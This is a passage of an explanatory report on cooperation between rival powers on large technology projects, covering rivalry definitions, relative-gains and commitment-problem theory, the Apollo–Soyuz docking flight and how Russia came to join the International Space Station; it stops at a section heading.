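# Joint technology projects between rival powers, from Apollo–Soyuz to the International Space Station and ITER

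## What counts as a rival, shared control and decisive technology

Since the 1970s, states that were planning for war against each other, or had only recently stopped, have several times worked together on large technology projects. The best known are the Apollo–Soyuz spaceflight, the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor. It is harder to say whether rivals have ever shared control of a technology that could decide which of them was stronger, and the answer depends on how "rival", "shared control" and "decisive technology" are defined.

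The Apollo–Soyuz flight of July 1975 joined an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit for about two days, using a docking system that engineers from both countries had designed together. The crews visited each other's ships and then returned to Earth separately.

The International Space Station (ISS) is a laboratory in orbit that the United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada run under a 1998 treaty, the Intergovernmental Agreement. Crews have lived aboard since November 2000.

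ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) signed the ITER Agreement in 2006. They contribute mostly in kind, supplying finished components instead of money.

- 1972: Washington and Moscow agree to a joint docking flight.
- 1975: Apollo and Soyuz dock.
- 1985: Reagan and Gorbachev endorse joint fusion research at their Geneva summit, the origin of ITER.
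- 1993: The station partners invite Russia to join.
- 1998: The partners sign the station treaty, and the first module reaches orbit.
- 2006: Seven members sign the ITER Agreement.
- 2022: Russia invades Ukraine while a partner in both the ISS and ITER.

### Rivals at the time

In this report, a rival is a state that another state plans against militarily, or treats as its main strategic competitor, at the time of the project. Some scholarly definitions are looser and others stricter. In *Analyzing strategic rivalries in world politics*, Thompson, Sakuwa and Suhas (2022) describe rivals as states that see one another as threatening competitors and treat each other as enemies. In *Strategic Rivalries*, Echevarria (2026) prefers a three-part test: the two states see their relationship as more adversarial than cooperative, they are in the same competitive league, and each is a source of threats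 that could turn military. Scholars have not agreed on whether rivals must have clashed or be roughly equal in power. Dreyer notes in *Perceptions of Rivalry* that some researchers count even Canada and the United States as rivals, because of unresolved maritime claims. A joint project between those two countries would reveal little about how enemies cooperate.

Whether a project counts as one between rivals depends largely on its dates. Steven V. Miller's *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*, a table of rivalries that the political scientists William Thompson and David Dreyer identified, lists the United States and the Soviet Union as rivals from 1945 to 1989, and the United States and Russia as rivals again from 2007. A second dataset, which Our World in Data publishes, dates the severe phase of the first rivalry from 1948 to 1989. By either dataset, Apollo–Soyuz was a project between rivals.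 The ISS became one only when the rivalry resumed, with hardware already in orbit. The United States and Russia had negotiated and signed the agreements between the two periods of rivalry.

ITER is a more mixed case than its reputation as a Cold War peace project suggests. It began in 1985 as a project between rivals. The American–Russian rivalry had lapsed by the 2006 signing, but Miller's table lists three other pairs of members as rivals that year: China with the United States (from 1996), with Japan (from 1996) and with India (from 1948).

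These dates are judgements, and some look odd. The table has the French–German rivalry lasting until 1955, even though West Germany had no army in 1951, when the two countries signed a treaty to pool their coal and steel. Rivals can also rank each other differently. According to peacesciencer's *Thompson et al. (2021) Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2020*, the documentation for a later version of the data, Russia treats the United States as its main rival, while the United States treats China as its main rival.

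### Four degrees of joint work

The loosest arrangement is exchange across an interface, an agreed specification for how two separately built systems fit and work together. As in Apollo–Soyuz, each side builds and controls its own machine and shares only the information needed to connect the two.

Under divided control, each party owns and commands its own part of a joint system, which is roughly how the ISS works. The parts may depend on each other so heavily that neither party could continue alone. Either party can then use the other's dependence to extract concessions, which is known as hold-up, but this leverage doesn't give it the right to command the other's part.

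A stronger form of shared control is a joint organisation that directs the work and answers to all the members rather than to any single government. Of the three projects, ITER comes closest to this, although its members keep their own fusion programmes and factories.

Another arrangement is mutual inspection of national facilities, in which each state keeps and runs its own plants and the other's inspectors check what goes on inside. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants under an agreement made in 1991, six years after their rivalry ended according to Miller's table.

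Shared control means that no single party can direct the technology without the others' consent, or that a joint body directs it. Of the four degrees of control, only the joint body meets this definition. An inspector can report that the owner has diverted material but cannot countermand the owner's orders. Divided control also falls short, even when the crews are friendly. The four degrees do not form a single ranking, however, because inspectors, who command nothing, may get into far more dangerous plants than any joint body has ever run.

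### Which technologies are decisive

A technology is strategically decisive if, were only one side to have it, military or economic power would shift enough to endanger those without it.

A docking ring is not a decisive technology, because a state that alone knew how to join two spacecraft would gain a convenience in orbit but no new power over anyone.

A rocket engine is harder to classify as decisive or not, because it is dual-use (it has both civilian and military uses) and its military value depends on what each state already has. One more good engine changes little between two states that already have long-range missiles. The United States bought Russian RD-180 engines for years and used them to launch military satellites. The same know-how might matter a great deal to a state with no missiles.

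A uranium enrichment plant counts as decisive technology in most settings, though an extra plant adds little to a state with thousands of warheads. The machines that enrich uranium to the few per cent needed for reactor fuel can also enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent suited to a bomb. Echevarria (2026), in *Closing the Gap Between Threat and Rival*, ties Iran's capacity to compete as a regional power to two things, uranium enrichment and control of the Strait of Hormuz.

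Governments behave as if such differences matter. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, an economic study of dual-use goods such as semiconductors and drones, finds that regulation of these goods and trade in them change with the security environment. It also infers from observed choices that the value placed on the probability of winning a conflict equals 2.5 times the annual GDP of the United States. This rough model estimate gives some idea of the value a joint project may have to compete with.

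### Why rivals hesitate even when both would gain

Suppose a joint project would bring one state 10 units of benefit and its rival 6. Both would gain, but the rival may refuse if it fears that the first state will one day turn its 4-unit advantage into military strength. This is the problem of relative gains, what one state gains compared with its rival. Joseph Grieco made it central to the realist case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), where he argued that liberal theorists had misunderstood why a world without a government makes states unwilling to cooperate. Ordinary people share some of this concern. In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek ran a survey experiment during the trade war between China and the United States and found that when both sides gain, people want to gain more than the foreign partner. However, public views about trade are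 only weak evidence of how ministers think about weapons.

Liberals reply that relative gains matter only under certain conditions. Snidal (1991) modelled the problem in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* and found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but fades with more than two competitors. Keohane and Martin (1995) drew on that work in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* to argue that large absolute gains usually outweigh this concern, and that its force depends on the number of major powers and on whether military technology favours attack or defence. They also argued that institutions can help by showing each member who is gaining what. Grieco objected, in his exchange with Powell and Snidal, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument.

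For this report's purposes, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Keohane and Martin concede that institutions will not matter when only two states exist and their interests are completely opposed. ITER, with seven members and a commercial payoff decades away, is far from that case, but two superpowers seeking a weapon that rewards whoever gets it first are close to it.

An equal split would not remove the worry either, because gains from exchange can turn into military power. Trade makes an economy more efficient, which frees money and people for the armed forces. Joanne Gowa built her account of trade on this side effect, and Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, concluded from it that free trade is more likely within alliances than across them. The same reasoning applies to joint projects. A partner can spend the money it saves on a space station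 on missiles, and its engineers take home whatever they learn. What the engineers take home is a form of technology transfer, the movement of designs, know-how or equipment from one party to another, intended or not. Export controls, the national laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and data abroad, exist largely to slow such transfer.

*Arming in the Global Economy* offers a counterargument. It models two adversaries and finds that trade between them lowers each one's incentive to arm, for any given level of arming by the other. Total spending on conflict falls if the two have similar resources, but otherwise one of them may arm more.

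### The commitment problem, with numbers

Even a fair bargain can fail if nobody can enforce it. A commitment problem arises when a promise is hard to believe because the promiser may later profit from breaking it. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traces several routes to war to this problem and finds that a large and rapid shift in power triggers each one.

The standard remedy for cheating is repeated interaction, since a partner who cheats now loses the benefits of later cooperation. In an example from *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), each player lost 15 points over three rounds of mutual cheating but only 3 over three rounds of cooperation. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon describes a case where this remedy fails. Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in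 the back. The prospect of future interaction doesn't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

A small example shows both situations. States A and B have a joint project that gives each of them 3 points a year. Each values next year's points at 90 per cent of this year's, so getting 3 points every year indefinitely is worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 today. At low stakes, a state that leaves with its partner's designs gets 5 points that year. The project then ends, and each state gets 1 point a year alone, which adds up to 9 in today's points. Leaving is therefore worth 5 + 9 = 14, less than the 30 from staying, so both states stay.

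When the technology is decisive, the two sides race if the project breaks up. The winner gets 6 points a year from then on and the loser gives up 2 a year, so winning is worth 60 and losing is worth −20. If A's chance of winning is p, the race is worth 80p − 20 to A.

| A's chance of winning the race | Worth of racing to A | Worth of racing to B | Worth of the project to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 30 |
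| 62.5% | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 80% | 44 | −4 | 30 |
| 90% | 52 | −12 | 30 |

At even odds both sides still prefer the project, so high stakes alone do not end it. It ends when one side believes it would probably win, and A leaves if it puts its own chance above 62.5 per cent.

B could give A a larger share of the gains to keep it in the project. At 80 per cent, B could let A have 4.5 of the 6 points that the project yields each year. A's share would then be worth 45 points and B's 15, and both would do better than in a race. Fearon and Powell both stress that such a bargain always exists when fighting leaves less to divide. It is difficult, however, to hold A to the bargain.

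Suppose the odds are even today, but both sides know that A is learning faster and will have a 90 per cent chance from next year. A will then insist on at least 5.2 points a year, because racing would bring it 52 in total, and it cannot commit now to accepting less. That leaves B at most 0.8 a year. Even if A gives B all 6 of this year's points, B gets at most 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 13.2. Breaking up today is worth 20 to B, so it leaves, even though neither side has cheated. In Fearon's version, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than a later attack.

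The outcome depends heavily on how fast A's odds rise. If they rise slowly, to only 55 per cent, B can always choose a race worth 16, so A cannot push B's payoff below 16. With the same sweetener, B gets 6 + 0.9 × 16 = 20.4, which is just enough to keep it cooperating.

Joint ownership is supposed to reduce the chance that one side gets far ahead. If B's engineers work inside the plant, A cannot build up a secret head start. If both sides receive results on the same day, neither pulls ahead. If the machine needs parts or people from both sides to run, the side that leaves has to start again from nothing. Fearon notes that a rising state may even want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because this can prevent an attack. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, likewise lists shared control among the ways to settle a dispute over something the parties cannot divide.

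These arrangements carry risks. The state where the plant is located can seize it, and people who leave take their know-how with them, regardless of who legally owns it. The features that make it hard to leave also make hold-up easier, so a government may become less worried that its partner will quit but more worried that it will demand better terms.

### Five questions for every case

- Were the parties rivals then? The date of signing and the years of operation can give different answers, as they do for the ISS.
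- What did they pool? It might be money, finished parts, designs, staff or the plant itself.
- Who could command it, both on an ordinary day and in a crisis?
- Who could leave, and what could they take with them or switch off on the way out?
- What would sole possession have been worth? This is the hardest to answer, because in most cases no state ever had it, and the best available evidence is what each government was willing to spend, or to refuse, at the time.

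## Apollo–Soyuz: two spacecraft joined by one docking system

The Apollo–Soyuz flight grew out of a safety proposal. In April 1970 Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, suggested to a visiting Soviet academician that the two countries fit their spacecraft with matching docking gear, so that either could help a crew in trouble. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project, in Apollo Explorer's web edition, the experts who briefed NASA's negotiators expected the Soviets to talk at length and then refuse. The negotiators returned from Moscow that October with an agreement to design compatible docking systems.

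That agreement covered only future spacecraft. The idea of flying together soon, in existing craft, came from the Americans. George Low, NASA's acting head, suggested it privately to Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, in January 1971 and got a cool reply. By June the Soviets had a space station, Salyut, in orbit, and both sides began to study docking an Apollo with it. In April 1972 the Soviets offered a Soyuz, their standard crew ship, in place of Salyut, which would have needed a second docking port and changes to its control system. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *U.S.-Soviet Rendezvous and Docking* (1972), NASA officials said the switch surprised them but did not change the aims of the test.

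On 24 May 1972 in Moscow, President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed a five-year agreement on space cooperation that included the joint flight. Soyuz took off from Kazakhstan on 15 July 1975 with two cosmonauts, Alexei Leonov and Valery Kubasov. Apollo followed from Florida about seven and a half hours later with three astronauts, Thomas Stafford, Donald Slayton and Vance Brand. The two ships docked on 17 July at an altitude of 225 kilometres.

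### Why the existing docking gear could not mate

When Apollo docked, a probe on the command module, where the crew lived, entered a drogue, or socket, on the lunar lander (NASA, *Docking*). Soviet ships used much the same method, which their engineers called "mama and papa". Two ships with probes cannot join, nor can two with sockets, so a rescue ship might arrive with the wrong half. The hardware also sits in the passage the crew need to crawl through. *Androgynous Coupling and the Engineering of Peace* (Jenks, 2021) quotes an interview in which Caldwell Johnson, who led the docking work for NASA, said it was like "having everything in the doorway".

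The Americans first proposed fitting an Apollo-type cone into the Soviet craft. The Soviets rejected this and a later, similar proposal. Boris Petrov, speaking for the Soviet Academy in 1971, called the approach a dead end because it had no use on future spacecraft. Jenks, a historian who worked from Russian archives and memoirs, adds that the Soviets did not want to hand over sensitive details of their craft and perhaps get nothing similar in return. Pride was also a factor, and Johnson used to joke that neither country wanted to play the female part in front of the world.

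### How the androgynous system worked

Engineers in both countries had already been thinking about a docking system with two matching halves. Because neither half was male or female, they called it androgynous. Either ship could be the active partner, which moves in and makes the capture, or the passive one, which holds still. Docking took four steps:

1. The active ship extends its guide ring, a movable ring that carries three solid guides, and pushes it against the ring of the passive ship. The guides slide between one another and centre the two rings.
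2. Capture latches catch hold, and shock absorbers behind the active ring soak up the impact.
3. A winch reels in cables and draws the active ring back, which pulls the ships together. Pins slide into sockets to line them up.
4. Structural latches, which are paired hooks around the rim, lock the ships to each other. They press the seals together, so that the joint is airtight and the crews can open the hatches.

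To separate, the crew releases the hooks, and springs push the ships apart. All of this machinery sits around the edge, so the tunnel through the middle stays clear.

The two teams settled the main features in Moscow in late 1971. Johnson had brought film of a working American model with four guides and eight hydraulic shock absorbers. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Syromyatnikov, wanted three guides and six electromechanical shock absorbers. According to Apollo Explorer's history, both had good reasons. A hydraulic absorber was most likely to fail by leaking and collapsing, so having more of them made a single failure matter less. An electromechanical pair was most likely to fail by jamming, so having fewer pairs left less to jam. Johnson accepted three guides because the Soviets had invested far more in their design than NASA had in its own. Some of his colleagues in Houston were furious.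 The final design took its capture latches from the American design and its ring and structural latches from the Soviet one. Each country built the shock absorbers it preferred, provided they could take the load.

Soviet hardware also set the size of the docking system. Anything wider than 1.3 metres would have needed a new nose cover for the Soviet rocket. Salyut, then still part of the plan, could not easily take a hatch wider than about 80 centimetres.

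Both countries later claimed the invention. NASA's history describes the Soviet proposal as a variation on an American concept, while Syromyatnikov wrote after the flight that the American hardware was "a copy of an existing Soviet design". Jenks concludes that the two teams had the idea at about the same time. That fits the record of the first Moscow meeting in October 1970, where Johnson and then Syromyatnikov presented much the same concept.

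### Two kinds of air

Even with an airtight joint, crossing directly between the spacecraft was unsafe because their atmospheres differed. Soyuz carried a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen at 14.7 pounds per square inch, the pressure of air at sea level. Apollo carried pure oxygen at about 5 pounds per square inch. A cosmonaut who crossed directly into Apollo would have lost two-thirds of the pressure around him, and the nitrogen dissolved in his body would have formed bubbles, causing the bends, a painful condition that also affects divers who surface too fast. The usual protection is to breathe pure oxygen for a long time beforehand to flush out the nitrogen.

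NASA fact sheets in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Apollo Soyuz Test Project* describe the engineers' two-part solution. The Soviets added equipment that lowered the pressure in Soyuz to about 10 pounds per square inch while the ships were docked. Crossing to Apollo then only halved the pressure, so the men could skip the long wait.

NASA built the other part, the docking module, a cylinder 3.05 metres long and 1.52 metres across that served as an airlock and had room for two men in spacesuits. It rode into orbit below Apollo, which turned round, docked with it and pulled it out of the rocket's second stage. One end stayed attached to Apollo and the other carried the American half of the androgynous gear. Men crossing to the other ship shut themselves in the module, waited while its air changed to match that ship's air, and opened the hatch at the far end.

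### How the two sides divided the work

Glynn Lunney directed the project for NASA and Konstantin Bushuyev for the Soviet Union. They oversaw joint working groups on subjects such as radio tracking and docking, each with an American and a Soviet leader. The groups agreed on a single set of interface specifications, and each country then designed and made its own hardware to meet them.

The docking group drew the core of those specifications in about a week. Four Soviet engineers came to Houston in the spring of 1972 and produced four sheets of drawings with the Americans. William Creasy, one of the Americans, joked that the sheets must break both countries' drafting rules. According to Apollo Explorer's history, the drawings needed only small refinements over the next three years. Other groups moved more slowly. Pete Frank, who chaired one of them, complained in his notes that nobody could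 trust the translations.

A problem late in the project shows how much freedom this arrangement left each side. In October 1974, during a test in California, two American docking units stopped about 6 millimetres short of closing. Misaligned test rails caused that failure, but Lunney came to fear that an alignment pin might jam in its socket during the flight. The Soviets agreed that the Americans could change the American pins and sockets, but would not change their own, because all three Soviet flight units were already assembled and taking them apart might have delayed the launch. American technicians then spent four to five hours fitting new parts to each of the American units that were in Moscow for testing. In January 1975 a joint test confirmed that an American unit and a Soviet one still fitted together.

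Nobody commanded the joined ships as a whole. Six weeks before the flight, Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told a group of senators that each crew would take directions from its own country throughout. In an emergency, he said, the ships would undock and each would deal with its own trouble. The CIA's memo on the session, *DCI Briefing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Urban Development* (1975), records his answer.

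### What each side had to reveal

| Subject | What the partner needed to know | What a side could keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Docking gear | Shapes, dimensions, loads, test results | Its methods of manufacture |
| Cabin | Gases, pressures, life-support data | Most of the capsule's design |
| Past accidents | Causes that might affect the joint flight | Failures with no bearing on it |
| Rockets and industry | Enough to judge whether the launch was safe | Detailed designs, factories and budgets |

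The Soviet space industry was part of secret military production, so NASA dealt with the Academy of Sciences, which did not build spacecraft. Jenks describes the Academy as a docking mechanism in its own right. The Soviets built a new test site for the project, away from their secret ones. American intelligence services could look over the project's paperwork. Smart, a senior NASA official, asked the CIA for comments before NASA approved the results of the late-1971 talks, in a covering letter titled *Summary of Results of the Joint US/USSR Working Group Meetings*.

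Accidents were the hardest subject to discuss. Three cosmonauts had died in June 1971 when their ship, Soyuz 11, lost its air during the return to Earth. The fault was in a valve, but NASA officials told Congress the following May that a hatch had failed, so they still knew little about the accident when the two governments signed their agreement. Lunney's team asked for a proper account in March, June and July of 1973. Bushuyev stalled and said that the Soviets should receive the American reports on Apollo failures in return. He promised to help only after the Americans showed him that Moscow already had the report on Apollo 13, the Moon mission that nearly killed its crew in 1970, and he would not put the promise in the formal minutes.

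Bushuyev often had to ask his superiors before he could release anything, and one Soviet report arrived 13 months late. Low nevertheless told a House subcommittee in October 1973 that the Soviets had met every obligation they had accepted in April 1972, as Apollo Explorer's history recounts. The Soviets also became more forthcoming. In April 1975 a Soyuz rocket failed in flight, and its two cosmonauts landed in deep snow after enduring nearly 14 times normal gravity. Within weeks Bushuyev had explained the fault to the Americans in detail, including the relay that failed and the explosive bolts that fired too early. He also explained that the same failure could not happen on the joint flight because its rockets used different parts.

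### The senators' objections

The most persistent critic was William Proxmire of Wisconsin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that Duckett briefed on 4 June 1975. At that session, Senator Walter Huddleston asked whether the United States would lose classified technology. Duckett replied that NASA was taking all the necessary precautions. He thought the Soviets would gain fairly little because much of the information on Apollo was already public. He expected their main benefit to be a close look at more efficient American training. He also expected very few technical benefits for the United States and said its gains would have to be political.

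Proxmire still held that the flight put astronauts at undue risk and benefited the Soviets more than the Americans. Duckett's estimate did not refute the second objection, which was about relative gains, because a small Soviet gain still exceeds an American gain of almost nothing.

On 2 July, thirteen days before the launch, Proxmire released part of Duckett's secret testimony. The Soviets already had two men aboard the Salyut 4 station, and Duckett had doubted that Soviet controllers were "in good shape to handle two missions at once". Proxmire asked NASA to wait until the Salyut crew came home. James Fletcher, the head of NASA, replied the next day that the Soviets would run the missions from separate control centres with separate teams and would give the joint flight priority. NASA calculated that the two missions would need the same Soviet ground station only twice, once for about half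 a minute and once for a minute and a half. NASA launched on schedule, with the Salyut crew still in orbit.

The worst scare Jenks reports came from an American mistake during the second docking, after the ships had undocked and switched roles so that Soyuz was active and Apollo passive. Apollo's side thrusters fired when they should have been off, and the ships met with two hard jolts. According to the Soviet flight director, the Americans denied the mistake until they saw the telemetry. This is a Soviet account, written years later, and Syromyatnikov conceded that his own side was partly to blame.

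### What the Soviets are known to have gained

On the eve of the launch, Proxmire cited CIA data indicating that there had been "some technology flow" to the Soviet Union and that later joint missions would risk more. According to the same data, the Soviets benefited mainly from watching how Americans managed a complex programme, which is close to what Duckett had said about training.

Experts still disagreed ten years later. *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), an Office of Technology Assessment study for Congress, reports that some believed the Soviets had picked up valuable information on command and control and on management methods, while others thought they had learned little that could hurt the United States. The study also cites a 1980 Congressional Research Service report that found "no evidence to date of any harmful effects". That finding is limited, since know-how can pass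 without doing any harm that an outsider would notice, and the Office of Technology Assessment added that nobody had specifically studied technology transfer through space cooperation with the Soviets. When critics and defenders named something the Soviets had gained, both usually named a way of organising work. The public evidence cannot settle whether better management later helped Soviet weapons programmes.

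The United States also learned from the Soviet Union. NASA's engineers saw Soviet laboratories and control rooms, learned about Soyuz failures, and were impressed by the good work Soviet engineers did with poor equipment. In 1982 the State Department listed space cooperation as one of four exchange agreements from which the United States gained more than the Soviet Union. However, that judgement covered the whole programme under the 1972 agreement, including a large exchange of data on Venus and on the effects of long spaceflights.

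### The cost, and why there was no second flight

NASA spent $214.2 million directly on the project, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. It also used an Apollo craft and rocket left over from the Moon programme, worth another $100 million, at no extra cost. The Soviets never published their budget. Critics called the flight a "costly space circus", and one House subcommittee worried that the science could not justify the expense, since only $10 million of the money was for experiments. Low said in 1973 that if the Soviets pulled out then, NASA might cancel the flight, because the experiments alone might not be worth the remaining cost. Either government could therefore have wrecked the project by leaving, although each would have kept its own ship and everything it had built.

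In May 1977 the two governments renewed the 1972 agreement for another five years, and NASA and the Soviet Academy set up working groups to study a flight of the new American Space Shuttle to a Salyut station. The two craft suited each other well because the Shuttle could carry people and heavy supplies but could not stay up for long, while a Salyut could stay in orbit for long periods. The planners assumed a first flight in 1981. Another group was to consider an international space platform.

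None of it flew, for political reasons. By 1978, with the two governments at odds over human rights, the White House questioned whether it wanted to appear as the Soviet Union's partner in another costly spectacle and gradually set the project aside. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made relations much worse. After Poland's communist government declared martial law, the Reagan administration let the whole space agreement expire in 1982 as part of its sanctions against Moscow.

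Some cooperation continued at a low level. American biology experiments flew on a Soviet satellite in 1983, and the two countries kept running a search-and-rescue satellite system with Canada and France. Reagan called for renewed cooperation in 1984, and Congress proposed a mock rescue between the Shuttle and a Salyut. By mid-1985 the Soviet government had not officially replied, and Soviet officials were calling Reagan's plan for missile defence in space a serious obstacle. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that this kind of cooperation is easier to end than to restart.

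### Did the engineering serve détente?

Détente was the policy of easing tension that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, pursued in the early 1970s. Jenks treats the docking system as a "technological fix" for it, an attempt to settle a political problem by engineering. In his account, the design suited the politics closely because its matching halves meant that neither country had to submit to the other, and its narrow interface let each keep its own system, much as the Soviet doctrine of peaceful coexistence proposed for the world at large. Both sides sometimes took equality to absurd lengths. When Soviet officials found that they had prepared better quarters for American observers than their own people had in Houston, they closed the new hotel and brought in plainer furniture.

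Jenks judges that the fix worked technically but failed politically, and he blames the failure mostly on American attitudes. The judgment is well supported, but his explanation relies heavily on a contrast between a crude parody of the flight in *Playboy* and a friendly cover on the Soviet magazine *Krokodil*. *Krokodil* was a state publication and could hardly have mocked the project, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the Soviet public thought. His explanation also plays down Soviet actions such as the invasion of Afghanistan, which damaged détente more than any magazine did.

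The Office of Technology Assessment makes a more modest claim, that cooperation in space has usually followed from good relations and there is little evidence that it produces them. This fits the dates better. The Soviet Union also began a second round of anti-satellite weapons tests in the mid-1970s, around the time of the flight. The flight gave détente a success that millions of people watched on television, and it taught a few hundred engineers to work together. But it gave neither government a reason to keep cooperating, because each still had a complete space programme of its own and would lose very little by stopping.

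The docking system outlasted the policy. Soviet engineers kept developing it and turned the guides inward. When the Space Shuttle first docked with the Russian station Mir in 1995, it used a Russian-built descendant of the 1975 design, so the clearest transfer of docking hardware was from Russia to the United States. Shuttles later docked with the International Space Station in the same way. The Soyuz ships that carry crews to the station still dock with a probe and a cone, so Jenks goes too far in calling the Apollo–Soyuz design a universal interface down to the present day.

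## How Russia entered the space station and how control was divided

At the time of Apollo–Soyuz in 1975, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a complete space programme. By 1993, neither the United States nor Russia could count on building its next space station alone. NASA had been planning a station named Freedom with Europe, Japan and Canada since the 1980s, but had spent about $10.3 billion without putting anything in orbit. In June 1993, the House of Representatives saved the project by 216 votes to 215. Russia had a working station, Mir, and plans for a successor, Mir-2, but very little money.

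Russia suggested merging the two programmes. On 16 March 1993 Yuri Koptev, head of the new Russian Space Agency, and Yuri Semenov, who ran the spacecraft builder Energia, wrote to NASA that a joint station could save "billions of dollars". *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) recounts that President Clinton at the time wanted a dramatic offer for his first summit with Boris Yeltsin, who was fighting his own parliament for political survival. At Vancouver in April the two presidents created a commission on energy and space under Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin. The commission handled most of the bargaining over the station.

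### The rocket engines for India

A dispute over a sale of rocket technology to India stood in the way of Russia's entry into the station. In 1991 the Soviet space-trading company Glavkosmos had agreed to sell India's space agency two cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to build more. The contract was worth about $350 million, nearly all of it for the technology. One American official thought the engines alone might fetch only $2 million or $3 million each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia to Scale Back Missile Technology Sale to India* (1993).

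A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen, which boils at about −253 °C. Such engines are very good at lifting heavy satellites but awkward in a weapon, because a missile must stand ready for long periods and the fuel keeps boiling away. Russian and Indian officials argued that the technology had only peaceful uses. The United States replied that the sale broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of mainly Western states that limit exports of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons and of the means to make them. Russia was not a member, but all the states that were had concluded that the sale was inconsistent with the guidelines, according to an American statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists.

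In May 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian agency. For two years neither could receive licensed American exports, sell to the United States or win US government contracts. Another document from FAS records that American officials said they might waive the penalties if the deal ended.

Russia badly wanted to earn hard currency by launching commercial satellites, but most communications satellites were American or contained American parts and could not be sent to a Russian launch site without an American export licence. In June 1993 the Clinton administration threatened sanctions that would have closed this market to Russia, and held out the prospect of billions of dollars in contracts if Russia gave way. Chernomyrdin postponed his visit to Washington while the dispute lasted.

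On 15 July Russia agreed to follow the MTCR rules and to renegotiate the Indian contract. It could still deliver engines, but not the means of making them. The next day NASA and the Russian Space Agency signed an agreement to study a larger Russian role in the station.

Koptev defended the cancellation to the Russian parliament on financial grounds. He said that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India, and that cancelling would also remove a future competitor in the launch business. India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993) reports his figures with some bitterness. Many Russian legislators were angry too. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal* quotes one group of critics accusing the government of trading the country's interests "for the political support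 of the USA".

The deal slowed India's cryogenic rocket program but did not stop it. FlightGlobal reported that under the new contract India was to get seven flight-ready engines instead of two, and that it sped up work on its own engine. India first flew its own cryogenic stage successfully in January 2014. Some American officials also believed that Russia had already handed over important technology before July 1993, though Lynn Davis, who led the American negotiators, denied it. Washington clearly gained Russia's promise about later sales. Russia became a full member of the MTCR in 1995.

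### The $400 million and the invitation

Gore and Chernomyrdin signed the main agreements on 2 September 1993. One committed Russia to the missile-export rules, another let it into the commercial launch market, and a third set out a three-phase joint programme of human spaceflight. American shuttles would first fly to Mir, then the two countries would assemble the core of a new station, and finally the other partners would add their parts.

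The United States also promised Russia $400 million. NASA completed the contract on 21 June 1994, with about $335 million for work on Mir and $65 million for preparing the new station. Officially, the money paid for services. But Yeltsin had earlier suggested that the United States make up the revenue Russia would lose by cancelling the Indian sale, and the American side had answered that a place in the station and in the launch market was sufficient compensation. Because the final sum was close to the value of the Indian contract, it probably served as compensation as well.

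The United States had signed a station treaty with its partners in 1988, but it settled the new design with Russia before formally telling the partners, on 16 October 1993, that it planned to invite Russia to join. All the partners issued the invitation on 6 December, and Russia accepted on 17 December.

NASA told Congress that Russian help would cut the cost of finishing the station from $19.4 billion to $17.4 billion. Congress's audit office, GAO, disagreed, calculating in *Space Station* (1994) that Russian participation would save $0.5 billion on the station itself but add $0.9 billion, plus about $1.4 billion in other NASA budgets. The $1.4 billion included the $400 million contract and $746 million for two extra shuttle flights. NASA objected that an extra flight cost it only about $40 million in fuel and other expendables, not the $373 million average that GAO used. Using NASA's flight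 cost with GAO's other figures still gives a net increase of roughly $1.1 billion.

Much of the extra cost came from a change of orbit. Spacecraft launched from the Russian site in Kazakhstan could not easily reach NASA's planned orbit, which was tilted 28.8 degrees to the equator. NASA therefore accepted a tilt of 51.6 degrees, which cut the load the shuttle could carry by about 13,000 pounds. In return, both Russian spacecraft and the shuttle could reach the station. After the shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, NASA grounded its fleet for more than two years, and Russian Soyuz ships carried the crews.

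Russian entry therefore gave the Americans a bigger station, with room for six people instead of four, but not a cheaper one. It also made the station politically safer. A year after the station survived a House vote by one vote, the House approved it by a margin of more than a hundred.

### Shuttle–Mir

The first phase was a rehearsal aboard Mir for the new station. Norman Thagard rode a Soyuz to Mir in March 1995, and six more Americans lived there over the next three years. Shuttles docked with Mir nine times, bringing supplies and replacing the American crew member. NASA wanted to practise docking, resupply and joint flight control before depending on them, and it tested equipment on Mir that it meant to use on the new station. Russia got the money and deliveries that kept its ageing station running.

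Work aboard Mir was much riskier than the two-day Apollo–Soyuz docking. In February 1997 an oxygen generator caught fire on Mir, and that June a Progress cargo ship hit the station and punctured one of its modules. An American was aboard each time. NASA sent the next astronaut despite criticism in Congress. The last shuttle left Mir in June 1998, and within months the first piece of the new station was in orbit.

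American controllers now had years of experience working with their Russian counterparts, which the Apollo–Soyuz engineers had lacked when they began. But neither side had to give up control during Shuttle–Mir. Russia still owned and ran Mir, and the United States owned and ran the shuttle.

### Was Russia a rival in 1993?

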